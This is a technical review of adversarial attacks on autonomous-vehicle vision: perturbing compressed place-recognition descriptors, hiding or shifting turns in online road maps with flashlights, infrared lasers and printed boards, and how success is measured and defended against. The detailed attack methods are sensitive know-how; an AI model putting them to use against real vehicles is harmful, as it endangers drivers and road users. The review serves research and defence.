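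Malone and colleagues also estimated how often the robot would get completely lost, assuming that this happens once attacks affect more than half of the images on a drive. By this rule, every drive with a detector succeeded, compared with 75 to 95% of drives without one. When they lowered the limit to a third of the images, only 10 to 20% of drives without a detector succeeded, while all drives typically still succeeded with detectors that had more than 60% correct alarms. These percentages are based on how often the attacks occurred, and the robot did not have to navigate using the false positions.

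### Attacking compressed descriptors

A robot with a large map has to store and compare many descriptors, so some systems compress them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, Li and Shang (2026) attacked product quantization, a common compression method. It splits each descriptor into several parts and replaces each part with the nearest entry in a fixed list of typical values, called centroids. The system then only has to store the number of the centroid chosen for each part.

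In the main configuration, a descriptor has 4,096 numbers. Product quantization splits it into eight parts of 512 numbers and represents each part by one of 256 centroids. Each centroid's index takes 8 bits, so the compressed descriptor takes 64 bits. At 32 bits per number, the uncompressed descriptor would take about 131,000 bits, roughly 2,000 times as many.

Compression can amplify small changes to an image. If part of a descriptor lies close to the boundary between two centroids, a slight change in the image can switch it from one to the other, and the stored code then represents a noticeably different descriptor. A change that does not cross a boundary has no effect on the code. This hinders attackers who use gradients, because the choice of centroid is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient there is zero.

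Li and Shang replace the hard choice with probabilities. If $f$ is one part of the descriptor and $c_k$ is centroid number $k$, the soft assignment is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\tau \langle f, c_k\rangle)}{\sum_{j} \exp(\tau \langle f, c_j\rangle)}$$

The inner product $\langle f, c_k\rangle$ measures how similar $f$ is to the centroid $c_k$, and a larger $\tau$ gives the most similar centroid a higher probability. Li and Shang set $\tau$ to 10. For three centroids with similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probabilities are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A small change in the image now changes these probabilities slightly, so the attacker can calculate which pixels to alter and in which direction.

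The attack has two objectives. The first, peak-targeted perturbation, is to lower the probability of the centroid that the system would normally choose. Li and Shang note the weakness that the probability may move to a neighbouring centroid that describes nearly the same thing. The second, distribution-wide perturbation, is therefore to make all the probabilities differ as much as possible from those of the original image. The attack measures this difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

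The printed formula for the second objective has the wrong sign. If $p$ stands for the original probabilities and $\hat p$ for those of the altered image, Li and Shang state that the attack minimizes the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p_k \log \hat p_k$$

and that this maximizes the divergence. But the cross-entropy can be split into two terms:

$$-\sum_k p_k \log \hat p_k = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$$

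The first term on the right depends only on the original image, so the attacker can't change it. Minimizing the left side therefore minimizes the divergence. In the example with three centroids, the cross-entropy is 0.64 if the attack changes nothing and 1.10 if it swaps the first two probabilities. An attacker who minimized the cross-entropy would leave the image unchanged. The first objective has the same problem, because minimizing its printed loss, $-\log p_b$, would raise the probability of the normal centroid $b$.

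The most likely explanation is a mistake in the printed formulas, since the attack clearly worked. But the full objective also has a term, with the correct sign, that pushes the altered descriptor away from the original. If the program followed the printed formulas exactly, this term alone might have caused the damage, and the published results can't rule that out.

The attack uses a small network to add limited changes to each part of the descriptor, then adjusts the image's pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255 over 100 steps of projected gradient descent. It is white-box because it requires access to the target network and the list of centroids. The following table gives the share of Pittsburgh test images whose best match was within 25 m, using ResNet18. The last column combines both objectives.

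| Code length | No attack | Projected gradient descent alone | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 81.7% | 51.2% | 36.9% |
| 32 bits | 85.2% | 59.6% | 47.1% |
| 64 bits | 87.5% | 65.4% | 54.8% |

Li and Shang's text gives 36.9% for the 32-bit code, but their table lists that figure for 16 bits. The text also gives losses of 68, 60 and 52% for the three code lengths, whereas the relative losses in the table are 55, 45 and 37%. The attack still does about 11 to 14 percentage points more damage than ordinary projected gradient descent.

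They attribute the weakness to quantization itself. The table compares longer and shorter codes but omits the obvious control, an uncompressed descriptor. In the study by Malone and colleagues, MixVPR did not use this compression and still failed on most of the altered images. The two studies used different images and tolerances, but an attack can evidently succeed without compression.

Li and Shang also inserted their attack network into eleven other place recognition systems, between the stage that extracts features and the stage that combines them. On a smaller Pittsburgh dataset, the share of correct first matches fell by 9 to 21 percentage points. This attack requires even more access than changing pixels, because the attacker has to modify the system's internal calculations.

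Finally, they tested the combined attack outdoors on a wheeled robot and a drone, over a total of six routes. Each vehicle took ten images per second and compared them with 500 stored ones. The researchers had trained the attack network in advance and fed its perturbations into the localization software once per second. Processing took 55 milliseconds with the attack and 32 without it, so the system could still keep up with the camera. Measured against GPS, position errors were smallest without an attack and largest with the combined attack.

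The trials used real vehicles, but the researchers injected the perturbations digitally into the pipeline and placed nothing in the scene. The trials therefore show that false matches occur on a moving vehicle with live images, but not that someone at the roadside could cause them.

The attack also pushes the match away from the correct place without choosing which wrong place replaces it. Choosing a target may be possible. Li and Shang cite 2019 work in which Tolias, Radenović and Chum altered an image so that a search engine returned results for a different image of their choice. An attacker could in principle choose a view from further back on the same street.

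### When a jump is easier to notice than a lag

A car can compare how far its estimated position has moved with how far it has actually driven. Let $\hat x_t$ be the estimated distance along the street at image $t$, and $o_t$ the distance the wheels have covered since the previous image. A simple check accepts the new estimate only if

$$|\hat x_t - \hat x_{t-1} - o_t| \le T$$

where $T$ is the largest difference the designers allow. At 50 km/h and ten images per second, the car moves 1.4 m between images. A jump of 80 m fails the check for any sensible $T$. A backward shift of 33 m that builds up evenly over 60 m of driving, roughly what the billboard in the 2022 simulation achieved, adds less than 0.8 m per image. With $T$ at 2 m, it passes every time. Making $T$ much smaller would not help, because the clean error also changes from image to image, and the car would reject many correct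 estimates.

Attacks on satellite positioning exploit the same difference. Xu, Han and colleagues describe an attack that guides a car to a wrong destination by continuously shifting its GPS position by small amounts, so that the false route still matches the shape of the real roads.

An isolated jump is the easiest error to filter out. In Li and Shang's trials, perturbations were added once per second, so at most one image in ten received a new one. A filter that takes the median of several recent estimates, corrected for the car's motion, would ignore a single wrong match. But with the fitted line that Brand and colleagues used, a single match 200 m behind the car would pull the estimate back by 83 m at first, and a few images later the estimate would be 33 m ahead of the car.

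The false matches also have to last for the car to miss a turn. In the earlier example, the car takes 14 images while crossing a 20 m approach region, and every estimate has to place it before the start of that region. In the Oxford study, 75.5% of the altered images had no match within 3 m on MixVPR. If failures were independent, the chance of 14 in a row would be about 2%, and lower if the errors also had to point backward. The true chance is probably higher, because neighbouring images look alike and tend to fail together. In visual SLAM, one false loop can be enough, since tracking continues from the new position.

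A jump in position can also look normal in some situations. After a long drive, loop closing may need to correct many metres of drift, so the software has to accept large changes in position. A car that has just started, or has lost tracking, has no reliable earlier position to compare with. If the stored images are 10 m apart, the estimate moves in 10 m steps even without an attack. A false match to the previous stored image would then look like a normal step that came slightly late.

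## Missed turns caused by a false road map, 2025 and 2026

A car can miss a turn even when its position estimate is correct. Some driving systems use the cameras to map the surrounding road as the car drives, and the car cannot plan a path into a side street missing from this map. This technique, called online map construction, avoids the cost of surveying every road in detail and keeping the survey up to date.

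### How a network draws the road

*MapTR* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the network that most of these attacks target. The network converts images from six cameras around the car into a grid of features seen from above. A decoder then fills a fixed number of slots with map elements. Each element has a type (road boundary, lane divider or pedestrian crossing), a confidence score and typically 20 points that form a line or an outline. The slots exchange information, so a clearly visible curb on one side of the road can help the network draw the other side.

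*TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) attacked a version in which the map extends 30 m ahead of the car and 15 m to each side. At 50 km/h, the car in the earlier braking example needs 28 m to slow down for a turn, so the turn has to appear on the map almost as soon as it comes within range. At 30 km/h, the car needs only about 7 m, which leaves about 23 m, or 2.7 seconds, for the turn to appear.

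To compare a drawn line $A$ with a real one $B$, researchers use the Chamfer distance, the average distance from the points on each line to the nearest points on the other. One common form is

$$d(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\lVert a-b\rVert\right)$$

Hu and colleagues count a drawn line as correct if this distance is below a limit, which they set at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m. Average precision (AP) combines the share of drawn lines that are correct with the share of real lines that the network found. A perfect map has an AP of 100%, and mAP is the mean AP over the three types of element.

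In *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran MapTR on 6,008 unaltered samples from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. MapTR missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5% of the samples, although Liao and colleagues had described its maps as stable and robust in complex scenes. Most of the errors were slightly shortened lines that would not change the car's path.

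### Why the networks favour symmetrical roads

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found a pattern in the more serious errors. They call a scene asymmetric if one edge of the road curves away while the other stays fairly straight, as at a fork or the entrance to a car park. They took 100 asymmetric and 100 symmetric scenes from nuScenes and reclassified each one from the map the network drew.

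| Network | Asymmetric scenes drawn as symmetric | Symmetric scenes drawn as asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 31 | 19 |
| VectorMapNet | 60 | 7 |

The bias is obvious in VectorMapNet, an older network, but much weaker in MapTR, where the gap of 12 scenes is only about twice its standard error. (The text of the study gives 35 instead of 31 for MapTR, which would make the gap somewhat clearer.)

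Lou and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the training data, in which only 24% of the scenes are asymmetric. They ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measured how much its output varied. The output varied less when the network wrongly drew an asymmetric scene as symmetric (0.178) than when it drew an asymmetric road (0.464), so the network was more confident in its mistakes.

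They also blame the decoder, where a boundary that curves away receives information from the straight boundary opposite and from its own straight section before the bend. Another cause they give is that the 20 points can move freely, so nothing stops the network from turning a curve into a straight line. They tested the role of the training data by adding asymmetric scenes, but inferred the other two causes from the network's design.

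### Hiding a turn or moving it closer

If something hides the start of a bend, the network relies more on the opposite boundary and may draw a straight road. Lou and colleagues used this weakness for two attacks. "Road straightening" removes the turn from the map, so the car may miss it. "Early turn" moves the bend closer to the car on the map, so the car may turn too soon and hit the real curb.

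The researchers carried out both attacks in two ways. In camera blinding, the glare of a roadside flashlight covers part of the image. This is a black-box attack, since the attacker only needs to try different positions and look at the resulting maps. The second method is a white-box attack that puts an adversarial patch on a roadside board and computes the patch's pattern with projected gradient descent.

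A program finds suitable scenes by comparing the curvature of the two road edges, and a model that interprets images and text removes false alarms. The program then ranks roadside positions by how close they are to the car's cameras and how well they line up with the start of the bend, and simulates the attack from the best ones. For road straightening, it looks for the smallest Chamfer distance between the drawn boundary and a false one that continues the road edge parallel to the opposite side.

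Lou and colleagues tested the attacks digitally on 100 asymmetric nuScenes scenes, with a simulated board 3 m wide and 2 m high. A conventional planner then searched each map for paths. They counted a scene as unreachable if the planner could not find a path to one or more of its goals, and as unsafe if a planned path crossed the real road edge. "Random search" in the table means trying random positions with the same limit of 400 queries to the network.

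| Result on MapTR | No attack | Light, random search | Light, ranked positions | Board, random search | Board, ranked positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightening: boundary AP | 48.9% | 43.3% | 39.9% | 44.7% | 39.0% |
| Straightening: mAP | 47.1% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 44.7% | 41.9% |
| Straightening: unreachable | 27% | 34% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Early turn: boundary AP | 48.9% | 47.3% | 46.2% | 46.6% | 44.2% |
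| Early turn: mAP | 47.1% | 45.4% | 44.4% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| Early turn: unsafe | 10% | 22% | 27% | 11% | 21% |

Road straightening made the goal unreachable in 17 of 100 scenes, in addition to the 27 where the planner failed without the attack. An unreachable goal doesn't necessarily mean a missed turn, because a car without a path might stop instead. For the early turn, random search with a light produced 12 of the 17 additional unsafe scenes, so the ranking contributed little there, though it contributed much more for the board.

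The attacks also worked on two newer networks, MapQR and GeMap. Road straightening raised the unreachable rate from 17% to as much as 30% on MapQR, and from 19% to as much as 39% on GeMap. On a version of GeMap that also uses lidar, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. Patterns computed on MapTR raised the unreachable rate on VectorMapNet from 58% to 73%, but the early turn did not transfer.

The attacks had the largest effects on VAD, a network that both draws a map and plans the car's path. Its mAP fell from 50.8% to as little as 19.4%, and its average path error grew from 0.77 m to about 3.7 m. These path errors are hard to interpret because all four combinations of attack and goal gave 3.69 to 3.71 m, although hiding a turn should affect the path differently from moving it closer. When Wang, Song and colleagues tested VAD on images containing their own version of the patch, its path moved by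 only 0.46 m on average. They had computed the patch on MapTR and used randomly chosen scenes, which may explain part of the difference.

### Tests with a real car

Lou and colleagues took a test car with six cameras to eight asymmetric scenes on closed roads in an industrial park. They recorded images from the same spot with and without a flashlight or a printed board 1 m square, and ran MapTR on the images. The table gives the number of scenes in which the map showed the intended error.

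| Goal | No interference | Flashlight | Printed board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Early turn | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

In one scene, the entrance to a car park disappeared from the map. The tests produced false maps from real camera images, but they did not demonstrate a missed turn because the car did not use any of these maps to drive.

In further tests, road straightening worked with either device in both cloudy scenes. At night only the flashlight worked, because the board was almost invisible. In a test with traffic, a passing vehicle briefly hid the start of the bend and made MapTR draw a straight road, so the same error can occur without an attacker.

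Wang, Song and colleagues built MIRAGE, a program that uses an image generator to search for realistic changes in the road's appearance, such as shadows or wet spots, that mislead MapTR. On 100 digital scenes, these changes removed 57.7% of the boundaries from the map, compared with 19.2% for their version of the patch. They then drew rough chalk copies of two patterns on a private road. One removed the central divider from the map but left both road edges, so it would not have hidden a turn.

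### A second light source

*TwinIR*, which shares four researchers with the 2025 study, examines why a single light sometimes fails. If the glare covers only one edge of a side street, the network can still detect the bend from the other edge, which Hu and colleagues call cross-boundary compensation. Their attack therefore uses a second light to cover the other curved edge. It leaves the straight edge across the road visible because that edge supports the false map. They use infrared light, which people can barely see but many camera sensors record, so that two sources are no more conspicuous than one.

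Hu and colleagues tested the method digitally on the same 100 scenes. The first three columns of numbers give the unreachable rate under road straightening, and the last three give the unsafe rate under the early turn.

| Network | Unreachable, no attack | One light | Two lights | Unsafe, no attack | One light | Two lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% | 44% | 55% | 10% | 27% | 30% |
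| MGMap | 26% | 40% | 51% | 13% | 26% | 32% |
| DAMap | 26% | 41% | 53% | 14% | 25% | 33% |

With two lights, road straightening lowered mAP by 8.2 to 9.0 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 7.0 with one light. The early turn lowered it by 2.8 to 5.6 points, compared with 0.8 to 3.9. Adding three more lights lowered mAP by less than one more point, which is consistent with the idea that the two curved edges provide most of the evidence for the turn. But Hu and colleagues did not test a second light in a random place, so part of the larger drop may come from more glare. The search also had more chances to succeed with two lights, because it tried up to 400 positions for the first and another 400 for the second.

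The early-turn figures are less reliable than those for road straightening. For MGMap with two lights, the mAP is 56.8% in the main results but 53.7% in the test with different numbers of lights.

For the physical test, Hu and colleagues parked a vehicle in a closed field, aimed infrared lasers at its cameras and computed the maps from the recorded images. One map showed a straighter road and another an earlier turn. They did not report a success rate or compare one laser with two, so the only evidence that a second source helps comes from the digital tests. The vehicle's cameras had no infrared filter. Many colour cameras have one, and it would probably weaken the attack considerably.

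### A false map compared with a false position

The billboard by Brand and colleagues delayed the turn announcement until the car had left the approach region. The next table compares that attack with the attacks on online maps.

| | False position | False map |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | The position estimate in the navigation module | The road map that the driving module uses |
| What happens at the turn | The announcement comes too late | The announcement comes on time, but the map shows no way into the side street |
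| How long the error must last | Through the whole approach region, growing unless it is already longer than the region | From when the turn comes within range of the map until the car can no longer make it |
| What the attacker needs | Access to a localization network for that area, and images of the street | Access to the mapping network (including its parameters for a board), and images or a map of the road |
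| Evidence from a real vehicle | None | False maps from real camera images, but no missed turn |

To cause a missed turn, a false map has to persist as the car approaches, but it does not have to get worse. At 30 km/h and ten images per second, the turn would have to be missing from about 27 maps in a row. Lou and colleagues attacked one chosen frame per scene, so their success rates do not show whether the turn would stay hidden that long. They note that the effect weakens once the car has passed the light or the board.

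Newer networks may make a false map harder or easier to sustain. *SatMap* (Mazumder et al., 2026) describes designs such as StreamMapNet that use several frames to keep the map consistent. Such a network might retain a turn it detected before the glare began, or a false boundary after the glare has gone. *MapGCLR* (2026) lists other networks that add older maps or data from earlier drives, which could restore a hidden turn.

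An attacker can also prepare a false map more easily than a false position. A localization network works only in the area it was trained on, so the attacker needs the car's own network or a similar one trained on the same streets. MapTR works on roads it was not trained on, and its code and trained parameters are public. But commercial mapping networks are not public, and neither Lou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues attacked one.

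A false map also creates a contradiction that the car's software could detect, because the car has an instruction to turn but the map shows no road to turn into. With a lagging position, the car appears not to have reached the junction yet, so there is no contradiction to detect.

### Defences

Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on 2,471 asymmetric scenes, which raised its boundary AP without an attack from 48.9 to 52.7%. In road-straightening attacks, the unreachable rate fell from 44 to 33% with the light, but only to 41% with the board. In early-turn attacks, the unsafe rate fell from 26 to 21% with the light and rose from 17 to 18% with the board.

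Only the improvement against road straightening with a light is clearly larger than the variation between the study's own results. The unsafe rate for the early turn with a board is 21% in the study's main table, but the starting point in its comparison of defences is 17% for the same attack on the same network. The improved figure of 33% is still higher than the 27% for the original network without an attack.

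*TwinIR* proposes no defence. Wang, Song and colleagues tested filters that clean up an image before MapTR processes it. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, restored 86.5% of the boundaries that their version of the patch had removed, but only 35.7% of those removed by MIRAGE. The filter works best against fine, noisy patterns, so it might be less effective against a printed board with coarser shapes. It would probably do little against glare, which can cover the bend completely.

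They also suggest checking whether shadows match the sun's position, comparing the map with lidar or radar, and comparing successive maps, but did not test these ideas. This last check could reveal a turn that disappears as the car approaches, but not one that was hidden from the moment it came within range.

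## How success has been measured, and what each measure leaves out

Researchers have reported the success of these attacks in metres, degrees, ratios and percentages of matched images. Most of these measures give the size of an error but not its direction, which matters because an error delays a turn only if it places the car behind its true position.

### The measures

Let $\hat{\mathbf x}_i$ be the estimated position for image $i$, $\mathbf x_i$ the true position, and $\mathbf e_i = \hat{\mathbf x}_i - \mathbf x_i$ the error. The mean position error over $n$ images is

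$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \mathbf e_i\rVert$$

On a flat street, each error has an along-track part and a cross-track part:

$$e_{\parallel,i} = \mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf u_i, \qquad e_{\perp,i} = \mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf v_i, \qquad \lVert\mathbf e_i\rVert^2 = e_{\parallel,i}^2+e_{\perp,i}^2$$

As before, $\mathbf u_i$ points in the direction of travel, and $\mathbf v_i$ is a vector of the same length pointing to the right. A study of late turns has to keep the sign of $e_\parallel$, because averaging absolute values removes the difference between a lag and a lead.

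Relative pose error compares single steps instead of positions. If $T_i$ is the matrix for the true motion in step $i$ and $\hat T_i$ the estimated one, the error is the motion that remains after undoing the true one, $T_i^{-1}\hat T_i$. If its movement is $\mathbf t$ and its rotation $R$, the two parts of the error are

$$\lVert\mathbf t\rVert \qquad\text{and}\qquad \arccos\frac{\operatorname{trace}(R)-1}{2}$$

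Chawla and colleagues reported each part as a multiple of its clean value.

Absolute trajectory error compares whole paths. Visual odometry and visual SLAM often start in a coordinate system of their own, so researchers usually first move and turn the estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible. If $S$ is this alignment, the error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert S(\hat{\mathbf x}_i)-\mathbf x_i\rVert^2}$$

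Nemcovsky and colleagues divided the error at the end of a flight by the distance travelled. This ratio depends on the length of the test, since a 20 m error is 20% of the distance after 100 m but 2% after a kilometre.

The usual measure for place recognition is recall, the share of images whose best match lies within a distance $r$ of the true position. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack meets a chosen condition, such as a position error above a threshold $\tau$. If $\tau = r$, each image counts toward one measure or the other, so the two add up to 100%.

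A task outcome, such as the share of runs in which the car misses its turn, measures the driving itself.

### Two errors of 20 m

Suppose a car drives straight for 100 m, takes an image every metre, and ends at L2, the last point from which it can turn safely. The approach region is the last 15 m. The estimated position is exact at the first image. From the second image on, one attack places it 20 m behind the car, and another places it 20 m to the right. Both leave the estimated heading correct.

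| Measure | 20 m backward | 20 m sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position error | 20 m | 20 m |
| Mean along-track error | −20 m | 0 m |
| Mean cross-track error | 0 m | 20 m |
| Mean relative pose error (movement) | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| Absolute trajectory error, no alignment | 20 m | 20 m |
| Absolute trajectory error, aligned | 0 m | 0 m |
| Deviation as a share of distance | 20% | 20% |
| Recall within 25 m | 100% | 100% |
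| Recall within 3 m | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate, error above 10 m | 100% | 100% |
| Turn announcement | Too late | On time |

When the car reaches L2, the backward estimate is at 80 m, still 5 m short of the approach region, so the navigation module has not announced the turn. The sideways estimate enters the region at the same moment as the car, so it does not delay the announcement, but a driving module that steered by it would pull the car to the left.

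The two attacks differ only in their along-track and cross-track errors and in whether the car misses the turn. The attack that causes the missed turn would even get a perfect score on recall within 25 m, the localization measure Li and Shang used.

The relative pose error is small because the whole shift happens in one step and the other 99 are correct. Alignment hides the shift completely, since moving the estimated path by 20 m makes it match the true one. Alignment can also hide a lag that builds up gradually. If every step comes out 20% too short, the estimate is again 20 m behind at the end, but the aligned error is only 5.8 m. If the alignment also rescales the path, as it often does for a single camera, the error is zero.

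### What the main studies measured

The next table compares the main attacks. In an open-loop test, the network's output does not affect the images that follow, as with the recorded drives in *DeepBillboard*.

| Study | Target | Attacker's access | Change | Measure | Controls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and colleagues | Localization network | Unlimited queries to own network | Scene (simulated) | Lag along the street, late announcement | Black, white and random boards | Open-loop simulation |
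| Chawla and colleagues | Visual odometry | White-box | Pixels | Relative pose error | Unaltered images | Open-loop, recordings |
| Nemcovsky and colleagues | Visual odometry | White-box | Scene (simulated or pasted in) | Deviation per distance | Black, white, random and shuffled boards | Open- and closed-loop simulation, recordings |
| Ding and colleagues | Relative pose networks | White-box, then transfer | Scene (printed disc) | Rotations within 15° | Plain tabletop, natural texture | Physical, no vehicle |
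| Malone and colleagues | Place recognition | White-box, then transfer | Pixels | Position error, recall | Unaltered images | Open-loop, recordings |
| Li and Shang | Place recognition | White-box | Pixels | Recall, position error | No attack, simpler attack | Recordings, digital changes on moving robots |
| Lou and colleagues | Road mapping | Queries (light), white-box (board) | Scene | Map precision, unreachable goals | No attack, random positions | Open-loop, images from a real car |
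| Hu and colleagues | Road mapping | Queries | Scene | Map precision, unreachable goals | No attack, single light | Open-loop, images from a parked car |
| Wang and colleagues | Stop-sign detection | White-box | Scene (printed sign) | Detection rate, stop-line violations | Unaltered signs | Closed-loop simulation based on real recordings |

The 2022 billboard study comes closest to measuring a missed turn, but it measured the announcement rather than the turn itself. The only closed-loop test of localization in the table is Nemcovsky and colleagues' test on a simulated drone, which did not include a turn that the drone could miss.

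### Why a high success rate may not change the drive

In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the simulated car stopped at every altered sign. This is the clearest evidence that errors in one component can leave the driving unchanged.

Researchers filmed printed signs at the roadside from a driver's path, split the distance from 45 to 4 m into nine ranges, and measured how often each network detected the sign in each range. The simulator then randomly dropped detections to match those rates.

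The car's tracking software starts tracking a sign after several detections in a row and drops it only after a run of misses. Baidu's Apollo driving software, one source of the simulation's settings, allows six misses. If the network still detects the sign in 90.4% of frames, as it did in one critical range, the chance that it misses the sign in a given six frames in a row is less than one in a million. This calculation, like the simulation, assumes that failures are independent. Real failures tend to cluster, so the simulation may have understated the attacks' effect.

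Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the car. Earlier designers had trained their patterns on all sign sizes equally, but a car driving at constant speed spends much more time far from the sign, where it looks small. If $L$ is the sign's real width, $f$ the focal length, $v$ the car's speed and $\eta$ the number of images per second, the number of frames $F$ at each apparent size $s$ follows

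$$\left|\frac{dF}{ds}\right| = \frac{\eta L f}{v s^2}$$

so a width of about 50 pixels is four times as common as one of about 100. Their first change was to sample sizes in these proportions. Their second was to concentrate on the critical range, which starts where the network normally begins to detect the sign and ends where the car must brake. The table shows the results for one attack on the YOLO v2 detector at 25 mph.

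| Pattern | Success at all distances | Success in the critical range | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Realistic sizes | 74.2% | 54.7% | 9 of 10 |
| Critical range | 78.6% | 67.1% | 10 of 10 |
| Both changes | 87.8% | 84.6% | 10 of 10 |

Sampling realistic sizes raised the overall success rate by only three percentage points, but the car went from always stopping to almost never stopping. Across the three redesigned attacks, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

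The outcome also depends on how hard the car brakes. In a test at 35 mph, one of the original patterns caused violations in 50% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 m/s², but in none when it could brake at 6.0 m/s². Component errors can also cause crashes without a redesign of the pattern. Wang and colleagues tested a published pattern for hiding pedestrians, printed on a T-shirt, and it led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. Their redesign raised this to 82%.

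For a late turn, the approach region plays the part of the critical range.

### The range of views in which a patch works

A single success rate also hides where the camera was when the patch worked. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, propose measuring a patch's operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds:

$$\mathcal E = \{\theta\in\Theta \mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

A condition $\theta$ describes the camera's position, orientation and lens settings, and $\Theta$ is the set of tested conditions. $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds under condition $\theta$. Yuan and Zhang test many conditions by photographing a real object from different sides and reconstructing the scene in 3D. They then attach a fixed patch to the object's surface in the reconstruction and render the scene with the patch from new viewpoints.

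To check the method, Yuan and Zhang put printed patches on seven objects, including three road signs and a laptop, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each. The patches fooled an image classifier in 45.26% of the photographs and 45.96% of the matching renderings. They report this as 99.30% consistency, which is 100% minus the difference between the two rates.

That figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the overall averages. At distances of 3 m or more and viewing angles below 15°, the patches succeeded in 24.7% of photographs but 42.2% of renderings. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on results from closer range. A billboard ten times as wide as their objects would look the same size from ten times as far away, but they did not test one.

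A simpler method, which reshapes a flat patch and pastes it into each image, had an overall consistency of 93.54%. But for steep views from less than a metre away, it predicted 60% success when the real patches almost never worked. The 2022 billboard simulation also pasted in its pattern, but it probably avoided this error because Brand and colleagues calibrated the pasting on a board rendered in each view.

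Yuan and Zhang then tested 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, rendering 2,457 views of each. Success was usually highest near the view used to design the patch and fell as the camera moved away. In the driving scenes, the envelope was lopsided because a car sees a roadside sign from only one side of the road. Designing the patch with random changes in angle, size and position widened the envelope considerably, but adding only blur and noise had almost no effect.

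Networks also fail in difficult views without an attack. For attacks that only have to make the network fail, Yuan and Zhang therefore report the attack gain, the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it. Localization studies need the same correction. The 2022 network had a mean error of 30 m without an attack, so its error would exceed a 20 m threshold in many images whatever the billboard displayed.

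The experiments covered classifiers and object detectors, not localization networks. The large tests also varied one condition at a time, whereas a car's distance and viewing angle change together as it approaches a junction. To cause a missed turn, an attack would have to produce a long enough lag at every point in the approach region.

### What a convincing missed-turn test would report

A convincing test would let the car drive by its own position estimate and count a miss when the car passes the side street on its first approach. The most important figure to report with the miss rate is the clean miss rate, measured with the same car at the same junctions without the pattern. A miss rate of 60% is strong evidence that the pattern causes misses if the car otherwise misses 1% of its turns, but much weaker if it otherwise misses 50%.

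The control boards should include ordinary advertisements, shuffled copies of the computed pattern, and many random patterns instead of the single random pattern used in the 2022 study.

Wang and colleagues ran each condition ten times, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to rule out a small one. If a car misses no turns in ten runs, its true miss rate could still be about 26%, since a car with that rate would make all ten turns about 5% of the time. For 60 runs without a miss, the same calculation gives about 5%.

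Repeating the test at one junction does not show that the attack works elsewhere, because every run passes the same buildings. Researchers should choose several junctions in advance, compute a pattern for each, and report the failures too. They should also test in bright sun, at dusk and at night, and vary the speed, which changes where L2 lies.

Testing a few fixed conditions can miss the point where the result changes. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) describes a way to find that point for visual SLAM in bad weather. The program starts with one condition where the software fails and one where it works, then repeatedly tests a condition between them to narrow the gap. On a foggy night version of a KITTI recording, a 3 m change in visibility increased the absolute trajectory error of ORB-SLAM3 about 93-fold.

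They studied weather and camera faults, not designed patterns, and defined failure by the size of the error, regardless of its direction. If failure were defined as a missed turn, the same search could find the speed at which a given billboard stops causing one. If researchers also published the signed along-track error for every image, others could calculate whether the same lag would cause a miss with a longer approach region or a different smoothing filter.

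## Whether other sensors and checks would catch the error

The car in the 2022 simulation could check its estimated position only against its own recent estimates. A real car has other sensors, so an attacker who misleads the camera also has to keep those sensors from revealing the error.

### How cars on the road find their position

Waymo's cars match live sensor data with detailed stored maps instead of relying only on outside signals such as GPS. To make a map, staff first drive down every street with lidar, according to Waymo (2020). The cars also have two inertial systems that track their motion and check each other. Waymo (2026) says the newest vehicles don't depend on cameras alone to perceive the road, because cameras, lidar and radar work as one system, with lidar and radar as a backup where the cameras' view is limited.

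The robotaxi company Zoox published its safety case in August 2026, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). The safety case, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), lists localization as one of five software functions. Zoox's earlier safety report (2021) mentions a localization and mapping system in a car with cameras and lidar.

Tesla relies most heavily on cameras. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) describes a single network that takes images from several cameras and data from the vehicle, and handles everything from perception to driving decisions. A billboard might mislead such a network, but the attack would be more like the earlier ones on steering than the one on a position estimate. Tesla's navigation can also go wrong without an attacker. An opinion piece on Teslarati blames wrong choices on conflicts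 between Tesla's map sources, including conflicts over the details of turns.

The best-documented system is Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It combines satellite positioning, lidar and inertial sensors to estimate the car's position. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a published error of 5.4 cm for this method. Apollo's localization does not use cameras, so a billboard could not directly bias its position estimate.

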